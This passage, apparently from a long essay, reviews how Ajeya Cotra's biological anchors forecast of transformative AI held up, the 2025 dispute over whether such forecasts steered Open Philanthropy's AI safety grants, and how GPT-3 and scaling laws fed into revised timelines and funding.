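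Yudkowsky also doubted that the calculation gives even an upper limit. Cotra's defenders could argue that it does, since developers can always fall back on an enormous neural network, but he suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. He mentioned Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that AI forecasts always put advanced AI thirty years away. The 2020 report's median of 2050 fitted the rule exactly, and he wondered how many adjustable inputs had contributed to the match.

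Karnofsky replied that Cotra hadn't assumed that transformative AI would come from deep learning. She argued that once the brute-force route became affordable, somebody would probably take it or a cheaper one. New methods could therefore bring the date forward but gave little reason to expect it later. He called this a "soft upper bound". On Platt's Law, he pointed out that people who had studied the same report had median forecasts ranging from 15 years or less to his own 40. He thought Moravec's prediction looked impressive given how few people in 1988 expected anything of the sort.

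Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method useful for bounding timelines. Using the report as a bound is reasonable when deciding whether to have an AI programme. If 2050 is more likely to be too late than too early, the case for acting on the probability of an early date gets stronger, and Yudkowsky's disagreement strengthens it further. A bound is less useful for deciding how fast to spend, because a funder also needs to know how much earlier than the bound the true date might be. Cotra recommended treating her numbers as a rough central estimate, because she thought the chance of a cheaper route and the many possible sources of delay roughly offset each other.

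### Which inputs failed

Alexander returned to the argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). By then, most informed guesses for the arrival of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he no longer considered a date in the 2050s plausible. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. It is too early to score the predicted arrival date, but the trends behind it are measurable. Alexander used John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 with Cotra's assumptions and those of Davidson's 2023 extension of her model.

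Effective compute is the amount of computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently researchers can use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold growth.

The biological anchors report came close on spending and the price of computing. It did not account for the possibility that companies would run each training job for longer, which turned out to matter somewhat. Its largest error was in algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods. The report projected that efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, but it tripled.

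Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, and even the original rate was much too slow. Astral Codex Ten attributes the underestimate to the choice of task. By 2019, matching the 2012 program was easy and left little room for improvement, while the most advanced systems still had a lot. Cotra had admitted spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

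The argument about anchors mattered less than the critics had expected. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist had come closer to the problem by arguing that a complicated model might depend on just one or two inputs. He thought the crucial one was the falling price of computing, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for price and efficiency trends. Ranges might have raised the probability of early dates, which was the number Open Philanthropy most needed.

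Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but mostly not for the reason he gave. AI developers got much further by scaling up neural networks than he had expected, and Alexander saw no change of method between 2020 and early 2026 large enough to make Cotra's measurements irrelevant. Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model and got a date of 2030 for AGI. Cotra had originally put the chance of transformative AI by 2031 at only 10%.

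### What the report changed

The report clearly influenced what people believed. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky called it the biggest input into his timelines apart from his trust in other people's judgment. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he described it as the forecast he found most informative. Even so, his own median was about 2060, ten years later than Cotra's. Epoch AI's guide, written by an enthusiast for the approach, suggests that the report had a major influence on AI safety researchers and mentions anecdotal reports that it had informed work on AI governance. By July 2022 there were enough summaries, critiques and rebuttals for Aldred (2022) to collect them in a reading list, *AI timelines by bio anchors*.

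There is much less evidence that the report changed how anyone spent money. When Cotra spoke to Filan, she named no budget, hire or safety grant that the report had changed, and Alexander named none in his 2026 retrospective. Cotra said the report supported what Open Philanthropy had already been betting on. By then she was looking for technical safety projects that hundreds of people could usefully work on. Filan asked whether the report had helped, and she said that learning about machine learning and meeting researchers had been very valuable. But her ideas for projects didn't come from any particular probability of transformative AI by a given date.

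She did mention one grantee, who had been working with Open Philanthropy since the report's completion to collect data on how quickly algorithms had improved in the past. That work addressed the report's weakest input, but the grant funded better forecasting and wasn't a response to the forecast.

After finishing the draft, Cotra turned to a question that could have linked timelines to budgets more directly. In *AMA*, a public question session in early 2021, she said she was trying to estimate how much risk the last dollar of long-term funding could remove. A funder could use such an estimate to decide whether to make a grant now or keep the money for later. A few months later she told Filan that the estimate was really hard to make, and that she was putting more of her effort into finding projects worth funding.

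Cotra's 15% estimate had no obvious effect on Open Philanthropy's budget. We would expect this if Open Philanthropy only needed to know that the early probability was above some minimum, because her estimate merely confirmed Karnofsky's figure.

A funder that adjusts its spending in proportion to the probability that transformative AI arrives early would have had more reason to react. Drawing a straight line between Cotra's 15% for 2036 and 50% for 2050 gives about 25% for 2040, which was 20 years away when she posted the report. If Karnofsky's estimate in 2016 was close to his stated minimum of 10%, the estimated chance of transformative AI within 20 years had more than doubled.

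## The dispute over whether forecasts steered Open Philanthropy's grants

Cotra's forecast had no obvious effect on how much Open Philanthropy spent, but Yudkowsky came to believe that forecasts like hers had controlled who got the money. In December 2025 he posted this accusation on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and asked people with inside knowledge to contradict it. Karnofsky replied, as did several people who had advised Open Philanthropy, received its money or worked on its reports.

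### The accusation and the test

Yudkowsky wrote that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists in Oxford especially, had expected advanced AI too late and underestimated the chance that it would ruin humanity. He thought these beliefs were "in control of funding" and that the organisation had promoted them over beliefs he considered saner. As an example of the late timelines, he cited Cotra's report, whose median forecast was 30 years away. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with the report mostly expected AI even later.

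His example on risk was Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which put the danger at about 5%. Yudkowsky accuses Carlsmith of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", splitting an outcome into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a small one. For example, six steps at 60% each come to about 5%.

The evidence that these reports affected grants is Yudkowsky's memory of what Open Philanthropy staff told him in person. The staff said that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on this sort of worldview. He took this to mean that MIRI should address those premises in its case for funding. He doesn't name the staff or date the conversation, but Carlsmith's report came out in 2021, so the conversation probably took place around then or later. He describes himself as an outsider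 who had mostly given up on engaging with the organisation.

He then said he would change his mind if somebody showed that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines and higher estimates of the probability of ruin had real decision-making power over substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that it merely tolerated internal debate would not count, nor would forum posts by mid-level staff.

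Yudkowsky also ruled out public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared people who made them to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will sink within the week, while someone else tries to get people into the lifeboats. This exclusion matters because Open Philanthropy said it was acting on a forecast of a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

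### What the people in charge believed

Yudkowsky correctly remembered the leadership's view on timelines. Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, said his 2021 post on biological anchors best recorded his views for most of that time. In it, he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-thirds chance by 2100. He could sympathise with someone who put the 2036 figure at 40–50%, but not with anyone who went higher.

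In the comments on that post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued for a higher estimate, writing that he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought about a point of no return by 2036. Karnofsky replied that GPT-3 had been out for over a year and nobody seemed to have got it to do economically relevant work in much the way a person would. By December 2025, Karnofsky thought Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth. He had raised his own estimate to more than a 50% chance by about 2031, and he accepted that his old dates might count as bad ones.

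The accusation fits Karnofsky's views on risk less well. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, he published a range for the chance of an AI takeover. In 2025 he said he would now put the top of a similar range lower, maybe around 50%. He therefore took figures far above 10% seriously while he oversaw the grants, which meets part of Yudkowsky's test. Yudkowsky wondered whether "takeover" might include some pleasant outcomes, but another participant took Karnofsky to mean something catastrophic.

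Other people around Open Philanthropy seem to have expected AI sooner than he did. MacAskill, replying to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, had the impression that their timelines were generally shorter than those in Cotra's report, and another participant recalled that senior advisers privately discussed short timelines in 2018. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, says that four people he hired early in their careers all "moved tons of money" within 18 months. He doesn't mention their timelines, so this shows only that junior staff had the kind of influence Yudkowsky asked about.

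Open Philanthropy's own reports also differed in their forecasts. Davidson's calculation from the history of AI research, as summarised in Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, gave transformative AI a 13% chance by 2060 and 20% by 2100, so that report alone implied no median date this century.

The Oxford part of the accusation is weaker. Six of the eight participants in Ord's 2017 exercise had medians of 2035 or earlier. MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky named as his example of an Oxford effective altruist, agreed that his own timelines had been wrong but denied that he spoke for the others.

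Cotra's date can also be defended. The economic forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out that her definition requires the world economy to grow by 20–30% a year. He considered a median of about 2050 still reasonable for that, and his own was around 2045. But the accuracy of her date doesn't settle whether it directed any money.

### Acting on the early scenario

A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded, conceded the most to Yudkowsky. The researcher had seen some of Open Philanthropy's thinking from the inside and agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin were a fair summary of its views around 2020. But the researcher didn't think those beliefs had made much difference to grants for technical research, because people almost always want to act on shorter timelines and higher risks than that, since those are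 the situations they can most easily influence. Cotton-Barratt had made much the same argument in 2015.

A participant known in the thread as Buck went further and said he believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money was aimed at scenarios with AI less than 30 years away and a risk of ruin above 10%. He thought the programme would have looked completely different if staff had done whatever was best for a world where AI arrives late and is fairly safe. As evidence, he cited the 2016 post in which Karnofsky said that a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years was important to giving the cause such high priority.

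Buck also identified a confusion in Yudkowsky's question. A hypothesis can strongly influence people who think it is probably false. All the staff could have expected AI to take more than 30 years and still aimed nearly every grant at the possibility that it would arrive within 20, if they thought money would do more good in that case. This is how Ruth and Hana, the invented forecasters with medians 40 years apart, ended up with the same budget.

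Nobody in the thread sorted the grants by the scenario they were meant for, and Buck admitted that he wasn't sure how to make his claim precise. Sorting them would be hard, because a new professor of AI safety is useful whether AGI comes in 2035 or 2055. Dewey's 2017 talk is better evidence than anyone's memory, because he gave it eight years before the accusation was made. He reported then that staff were judging projects by how useful they would be if AGI came early.

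Karnofsky said he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years, and whether it was already doing those things. He compared himself to a trader who has to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, but doesn't need a full set of probabilities for its future price.

Karnofsky offers no document from the time to support this claim, and he has a reputation to protect. When he wrote, he was working at Anthropic, where his wife is president and a co-founder. The podcast host Robert Wiblin notes that this gives him a big financial stake in the company and makes it impossible for others to see him as independent. The stake is a stronger reason to doubt his views on AI companies than to doubt his memory of old grants. He was also frank about his forecasts where he had a record to check them against, so dismissing the rest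 of his account would be too harsh.

Karnofsky wrote that any probability of AGI by 2036 between 10% and 50% had seemed to him "plenty to motivate urgent action". A funder who set spending in proportion to that probability would spend up to five times as much at the top of the range as at the bottom. Karnofsky treated the whole range as sufficient, which supports the idea that Cotra's report left so few traces because he only needed the probability to be above some minimum.

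Yudkowsky did not really dispute where the money was aimed. He answered that the well-dressed passenger's guilt depends on what would have happened without him. In his view, only ChatGPT got people to take the danger seriously, and Open Philanthropy's influence after that was strongly harmful. He added that a funder who thinks the danger is distant and modest tends to pay for papers that do more harm than good. Buck concluded that his own claims, even if true, would not change Yudkowsky's mind. By then they were arguing about whether the grants had helped, and evidence about the funder's motives could not settle that.

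### A report that straddled ChatGPT

If Open Philanthropy took shorter timelines seriously only after ChatGPT made them respectable, its research should have changed after November 2022. One report seems at first to fit this pattern. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) examined how fast AI would improve as it approached and passed human level. He posted the draft on 23 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out.

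Davidson built on Cotra's framework but allowed for AI systems speeding up AI research before they become transformative. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his main prediction was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and would be significantly superhuman within another year. The former Berkeley researcher said that Davidson's report also implied much shorter timelines than Cotra's, and that its account of AI speeding up AI research was the main thing missing from Cotra's.

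A contributor who was heavily involved in the engineering wrote in the thread that the basic model and argument existed by December 2021, in a spreadsheet Davidson had made. Davidson then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking how much the results depended on his assumptions. According to the contributor, the report was more or less final well before ChatGPT's release.

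This testimony comes from someone involved in the work, but it is specific, and the spreadsheet's edit history could confirm or refute it. It also fits the other evidence. Davidson had published two other reports in March and June 2021, which would have left him free to start this one later that year. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch staff coded the model and ran the simulations, and that collaboration would have been hard to start and finish in eight weeks.

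So ChatGPT almost certainly didn't prompt the report, but it's harder to say whether it affected the publication date. The former Berkeley researcher thought a cynical explanation was implausible because a large and dysfunctional organisation would have had to notice that opinion had shifted, change its strategy, tell the staff and polish the report, all within two months. But if the report was nearly finished before ChatGPT, as the contributor says, somebody only had to decide to release it. It didn't have to be perfect either, since GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* still called it a draft in March 2023. The researcher's reply to the cynics drew on experience of how the team worked, including its slow rounds of expert review, which is reasonable evidence against deliberate delay but doesn't rule it out.

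The report doesn't satisfy Yudkowsky's test in either case. For at least a year before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy paid for research that pointed to shorter timelines, but it promoted that research only after ChatGPT's release, and nobody in the thread named a grant that the model had changed. The December 2021 date rules out ChatGPT as the cause, but not GPT-3, which came out a year and a half earlier.

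### Budgets, grantees and what applicants said

Yudkowsky's accusation combines three claims: that forecasts set the size of the AI budget, determined who received grants, and influenced what applicants told the funder. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

The thread contains very little about the size of the budget, and nobody produced a figure or a memo tying one to a date for AGI. The most relevant evidence is Karnofsky's account of the advice he turned down. He says many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted more aggressive funding of alignment research and less effort on policy. He also recalls a common attitude that grantmakers should try to give out as much money as possible, and says he wouldn't want more of it even if AGI were a year away.

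If that is right, his standards for a good grant limited spending more than his forecast did. The older documents are consistent with this explanation, though it is a convenient one for someone whose critics think he spent too little. In 2016 he had complained that too few grants were ready to make, and his plan at the end of 2017 to hold overall giving roughly steady covered every cause, not only AI.

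MIRI is the natural test case for the choice of grantees, since Yudkowsky's evidence concerns its chances. One participant had heard that academics Open Philanthropy consulted dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. The same participant recalled that Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lower figure because of how a larger one would look. The story about the academics is only a rumour, but Open Philanthropy did mention a worry about appearances when it raised MIRI's funding in 2017.

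That increase came a few months after MIRI announced that it expected AGI sooner, so a disagreement about dates didn't stop MIRI from getting money then. The conversation Yudkowsky remembers probably took place several years later, and things may have changed by then. If a funder's staff recommend two reports as the house view, a grantee could easily take that as a condition of funding, even if the staff meant only to be helpful. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, so he isn't a neutral witness, and the staff he spoke to haven't given their version. Open Philanthropy's internal notes on the grants it rejected or cut would settle the matter.

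Yudkowsky claimed that funding both selected applicants with acceptable views and taught the rest where their "bread is buttered". He did not estimate how much each effect contributed. The former Berkeley researcher replied that a member of Open Philanthropy's staff had once refused to reveal an opinion, because the organisation didn't want its grantees to fit their work to its beliefs. The researcher found this frustrating and insisted that the Berkeley group had strong opinions of its own.

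The refusal suggests that staff took the danger seriously, but it would have given limited protection, since anyone could read Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports and guess what the funder thought. Yudkowsky also remembers staff telling him the funder's view outright. Both accounts can be true of an organisation with many employees and no firm rule.

Yudkowsky suggested that superforecasters, people with excellent records in prediction contests, had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. He cited a forecast that AI had only a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another participant looked up a large 2022 tournament that seemed to be the source and found that its superforecasters had given AI a chance of at least 5%.

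The superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy did, which is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky. They thought the largest training run of 2030 would cost $100 million, whereas Cotra had expected one to cost $1 billion by 2025. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. People trying to please Open Philanthropy by agreeing with it would have given earlier dates.

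Yudkowsky replied that a funder in this position secretly wants to hear that it is too alarmed, so forecasters could have pleased it by being more sceptical. Someone else objected that it is just as easy to invent reasons why the funder would want to hear the opposite. If both agreement and disagreement count as flattery, the forecasts can't be used to test whether forecasters were flattering the funder. Yudkowsky then conceded that the superforecasters might have been honest but bad at predicting AI.

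Forecasts made without Open Philanthropy's money would be a better comparison, and one participant thought that Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned some. Steinhardt, who had helped produce the 2016 estimate as a technical adviser, replied that Open Philanthropy had paid for those too. He added that he had also consulted some very good forecasters who specialised in AI, as a check, and that they too were surprised by how fast it progressed. That makes an honest mistake more likely than flattery, at least for forecasters. Researchers applying for grants depended on the funder far more, and nobody in the thread compared what they wrote to Open Philanthropy with what they wrote elsewhere.

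## GPT-3 and the revision of timelines from 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 came out two and a half years before ChatGPT, early enough to have shortened timelines at Open Philanthropy while most of the public still ignored language models. In August 2022 Cotra announced that her timelines had become much shorter. By then researchers had founded three organisations that worked partly or wholly on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had invited proposals from anyone with a suitable project. The dates and Cotra's reasons fit poorly with the apparent explanation that GPT-3 shortened forecasts and the shorter forecasts led to these efforts.

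### What OpenAI learned from making models bigger

A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported what happened to the loss when OpenAI trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. It fell along a smooth curve:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

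N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The loss followed similar curves as training data and computing power increased, as long as nothing else was the bottleneck. The arrangement of the network had little effect on the loss.

These were poor returns, since ten times the computing power cut the loss by only about 11%. But they were predictable, so a developer could estimate the gain from a larger model before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models learned more from each example. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times bigger and use only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

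GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. By the formula above, that increase alone should reduce the loss by about 30%. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) and found that the loss kept falling with computing power along the earlier trend for another two orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure.

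A lower loss matters little to forecasters unless useful abilities come with it. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples to do well at a particular task. GPT-3 users could instead put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, and the model would often continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Examples in the prompt also helped larger models more than smaller ones.

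| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 68.0% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.0% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| HellaSwag (choose the best ending) | 85.6% | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| Natural Questions (detailed factual questions) | 44.5% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

Other researchers had noticed that doubling a model's size had recently improved scores on the LAMBADA test by only 1.5%, and had concluded that much more hardware and data were "not the path forward". But GPT-3 beat the previous best score by eight percentage points without being given an example. On Natural Questions, though, it fell well short of specially trained systems, and it did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

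### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern drew the boldest conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that intelligence comes from simple neural networks and simple learning methods applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. Gwern argued that abilities that seem to need new designs, such as learning a task from a few examples, appear once the network is big enough. Gwern had read the scaling papers and still expected the gains to shrink at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 passed that size with no visible departure from the trend.

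GPT-3 was also cheap to train. Gwern put the cost at about $5 million and thought that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10–100 million, which a large company could easily afford. If reaching AGI requires no new ideas, its date depends largely on how fast chips improve and budgets grow, and forecasters can extrapolate both. Cotra's 2020 model worked this way, and it relied heavily on Kaplan and colleagues for how much data a network of a given size would need.

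Extrapolating the curves was riskier than their smoothness suggested. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local empirical models, because their slopes can differ from one setting to another. The laws also predict loss, which is only an indirect guide to ability, so *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* had to project benchmark scores separately, using the results of the eight models. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, Nostalgebraist, the blogger who later criticised Cotra's model, predicted that bigger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. The prediction was wrong, but an informed person could still make it after seeing GPT-3.

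GPT-3 helps separate the effects of publicity from those of surprise. Gwern complained that the announcement had "sunk almost without a trace", with no blog post or media campaign and little interest from researchers. The public took some notice after OpenAI gave a limited number of people access. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern mocked researchers who now found the gains from model size too obvious to be interesting. So the people most likely to revise their timelines in 2020 were specialists who had followed the scaling papers, and newspaper coverage can't explain much of what safety funders did next.

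### Cotra's new numbers

Cotra's update compares her views in the summer of 2022 with those in her 2020 report.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Date in 2020 forecast | Date in 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

The probability she gave to transformative AI arriving by 2036, the year in Karnofsky's original estimate, rose from 15% to 35%. That roughly triples the odds, from 15:85 to 35:65. It implies that what she had learned or worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

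Her near-term probability changed as much as her median. She raised her estimate of the chance of arrival within 20 years from about 25% to slightly over 50%, which gave even a funder who cared only about that period reason to notice. A funder whose spending was proportional to that chance would have roughly doubled its budget.

The numbers were rough, and Cotra expected them to be volatile. Readers pointed out that they implied the probability of transformative AI would rise by nearly 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by only 1 point a year until 2050. She answered that spending on AI was growing fast from a low base and would be hard to keep increasing by the 2040s, so the yearly chance should fall if the boom ended without transformative AI. The early years were harder to defend, because she gave 10% by about 2026, only 5 points more by 2030, and then 20 points more in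 the next six years.

### New evidence and second thoughts

Cotra listed her reasons for shorter timelines roughly in order of importance. The table keeps her order and adds the two reasons for longer timelines.

| Reason | Effect on her timelines | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research would be enough to transform the world | Shorter | Second thoughts |
| Such AI may not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do | Shorter | Second thoughts |
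| A language model scaled up to roughly brain size deserves its own anchor | Shorter | Second thoughts |
| More investment, and AI itself, could speed up work on chips and training methods | Shorter | Second thoughts |
| Deep learning had not hit a wall since 2020 | Slightly shorter | Observed progress |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters had predicted | Shorter, by an uncertain amount | Observed progress |
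| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed | Shorter | Corrected input |
| Large models need more training data than she had thought | Longer | New research result |
| Companies had found few valuable uses for language models | Longer | Observed lack of progress |

In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a system that did most of the work of AI researchers would be enough. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist on their own, they would need only one with AI systems that made their research ten times faster. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

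The lower bar made the second change possible. In her 2020 forecast, Cotra assumed a system that learned unfamiliar skills efficiently, but a system that mainly writes and tests code could work on tasks similar to those in its training.

Cotra made this change because she revised her view that the first transformative systems would need to be able to master something new over a long period. She said GPT-3's ability to learn from a prompt wasn't much evidence about this kind of learning. A person who speaks English and French would understand the task at once from two examples of translation, and the model already knew both languages. She wanted to see a system do something like master an unfamiliar video game after a few hours of play. She had seen no good evidence that developers could train this ability more cheaply than she had thought.

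The new anchor had a similar origin. A language model gets feedback after about a second of subjective experience, at the low end of the range Cotra had considered for short tasks. She had thought of this possibility in 2020 but found it less important. For the fourth reason, she drew on Davidson's research into how AI progress responds to investment, which became his 2023 report on takeoff speeds.

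The price correction was large but changed the forecast date less than one might expect. In the simplified version of her model, where the price of computing, company spending and training methods all improve at the same pace, a tenfold error in the starting price moves the date by a little under three years.

Some of the news favoured later dates. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers should increase data in proportion to parameters, whereas Cotra had assumed a slower increase. This improvement in training can make AGI look further away if a forecaster has already fixed the size of the model by comparing it with a brain, because a model of that size now needs more data. But it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Cotra had also expected more commercial products by the time of the 2022 revision, such as assistants that write emails and do simple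 shopping, though ChatGPT came out a few months later.

GPT-3 isn't on the list, because Cotra had already accounted for it in her 2020 forecast. She also wrote that she hadn't closely tracked new capabilities in the two years that followed. Her four main reasons were arguments that someone could have made in 2020, and she credited several of them to conversations with Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Carl Shulman.

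Milestones may still have made those arguments easier to accept. When a reader asked about automating AI research, Cotra replied that current coding models could already help with small parts of a researcher's work and that later ones would do more. She might have found the lower bar less convincing without such systems. She also acknowledged social pressure, since most of her friends expected AI soon and people had constantly told her for two years that her timelines were too long. But a big revision would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to update slowly.

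### Investment between the two forecasts

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3 |
| September 2020 | Cotra posts her draft report |
| 2021 | Researchers found Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center |
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy calls for alignment proposals and funds a project on misaligned language models |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy funds proposals from the call and a new class of doctoral students |
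| August 2022 | Cotra publishes her revised timelines |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy makes grants to the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Only the grants in the last row came after Cotra published her revision. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records $5.16 million in general support for an organisation that does technical research and field-building. The Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million over two years, but it had already received support in March, so the revision can't have started that relationship.

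However, Cotra called her post a catalogue of "fairly gradual changes", so she had probably revised her timelines part of the way by the autumn of 2021, before she published it. She also helped to write the call for proposals, which came out on 28 October in abergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021). Asya Bergal, who posts as abergal, wrote the main text with Nick Beckstead. The people running the programme could easily have heard about Cotra's revision privately.

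Open Philanthropy's call for proposals gives little sign that timelines had been revised. It offered up to $1 million over two years for work on measuring risks, improving human feedback, understanding how neural networks work internally, and making models truthful. It also explained why powerful AI might pursue undesirable goals and seek power. On timing, Beckstead and Bergal wrote only that it was plausible that AI would do most productive labour more cheaply than people "later this century", which is consistent with a median forecast of either 2040 or 2080. At the least, they didn't think they needed shorter timelines to justify the programme.

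They did commit themselves to a view about what kind of AI would arrive, since the call focused on systems built from large neural networks and offered to pay for access to OpenAI's models. This was a direct response to GPT-3 and similar models, which gave researchers something to experiment on. Earlier that month, Open Philanthropy had awarded $425,800 to Ethan Perez, who planned to supervise four engineers studying misalignment in language models, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. Such a project would have made much less sense in 2016, regardless of anyone's timelines.

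Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives a total of $14,459,002 for the winning proposals, while Good Ventures' page on the same grants (2022) gives $16,604,737 and lists professors at Princeton, Stanford and Toronto among the recipients. In the same month, Open Philanthropy committed about $1.84 million over five years to eleven doctoral students (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2022). Longterm Wiki's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* lists a four-year grant of $13.3 million in 2022 for research on trends in AI and computing. Projects this long could still have seemed worthwhile to a funder with Cotra's new median of 2040, though a funder with rapidly shortening timelines might have moved money away from them.

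Annual totals don't show whether funding jumped after GPT-3 either. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the organisation's yearly AI grants from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9 million a year. Grilo's projections imply that it runs from about $3 million in 2015 to $59 million in 2021, in 2020 dollars. But it explains only 42% of the variation between years, partly because the database counts a grant like the $30 million for OpenAI in a single year. With only seven such uneven totals, a real jump could be hidden or a false one could appear.

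The large and lasting increase that should have shown up later did not. Technical safety grants peaked in 2022 and then fell. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023 at about $46 million, below where Grilo's line would have put it, although the two definitions differ. The big increases came in 2025 and 2026.

Some of the new money in 2021 came from donors other than Open Philanthropy. The same overview lists gifts to MIRI of $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Buterin. Cryptocurrency prices were booming, as they had been in 2017, so sudden wealth explains these gifts at least as well as GPT-3 does.

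### The founders' timelines

The new organisations may be better evidence that scaling influenced safety work. Five of Anthropic's seven co-founders had co-written the GPT-3 paper: Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Amodei had also guided the work on scaling laws. The five knew the results before almost anyone else and set up a company to build large models and study their safety.

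The papers don't establish that Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they expected AGI soon. Kaplan and colleagues predicted that larger models would perform better and gave no date for AGI. Amodei's best-known early forecast came in 2023. According to *The case for AGI by 2030*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a system might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation. He said this after two more years of progress, so we can't infer from it what he thought in 2021. If he did expect rapid progress when he left, GPT-3 may not have been the reason, because he had been one of the advisers behind Karnofsky's 2016 estimate.

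Anthropic is also hard to count as safety investment, since most of its money goes into building and selling AI. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* roughly estimates that 10 to 40 of its 164 employees worked on safety a few years after its founding, at a cost of $6–32 million a year. Even so, $32 million is more than half of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, started the Alignment Research Center. The closest thing to a statement about scaling comes from its funder, Open Philanthropy, which explained that the centre looked for techniques that developers could use in existing systems and that would "effectively scale up to future systems" (quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*). This explains why work on current models might stay useful, but gives no indication of when the future systems will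 arrive.

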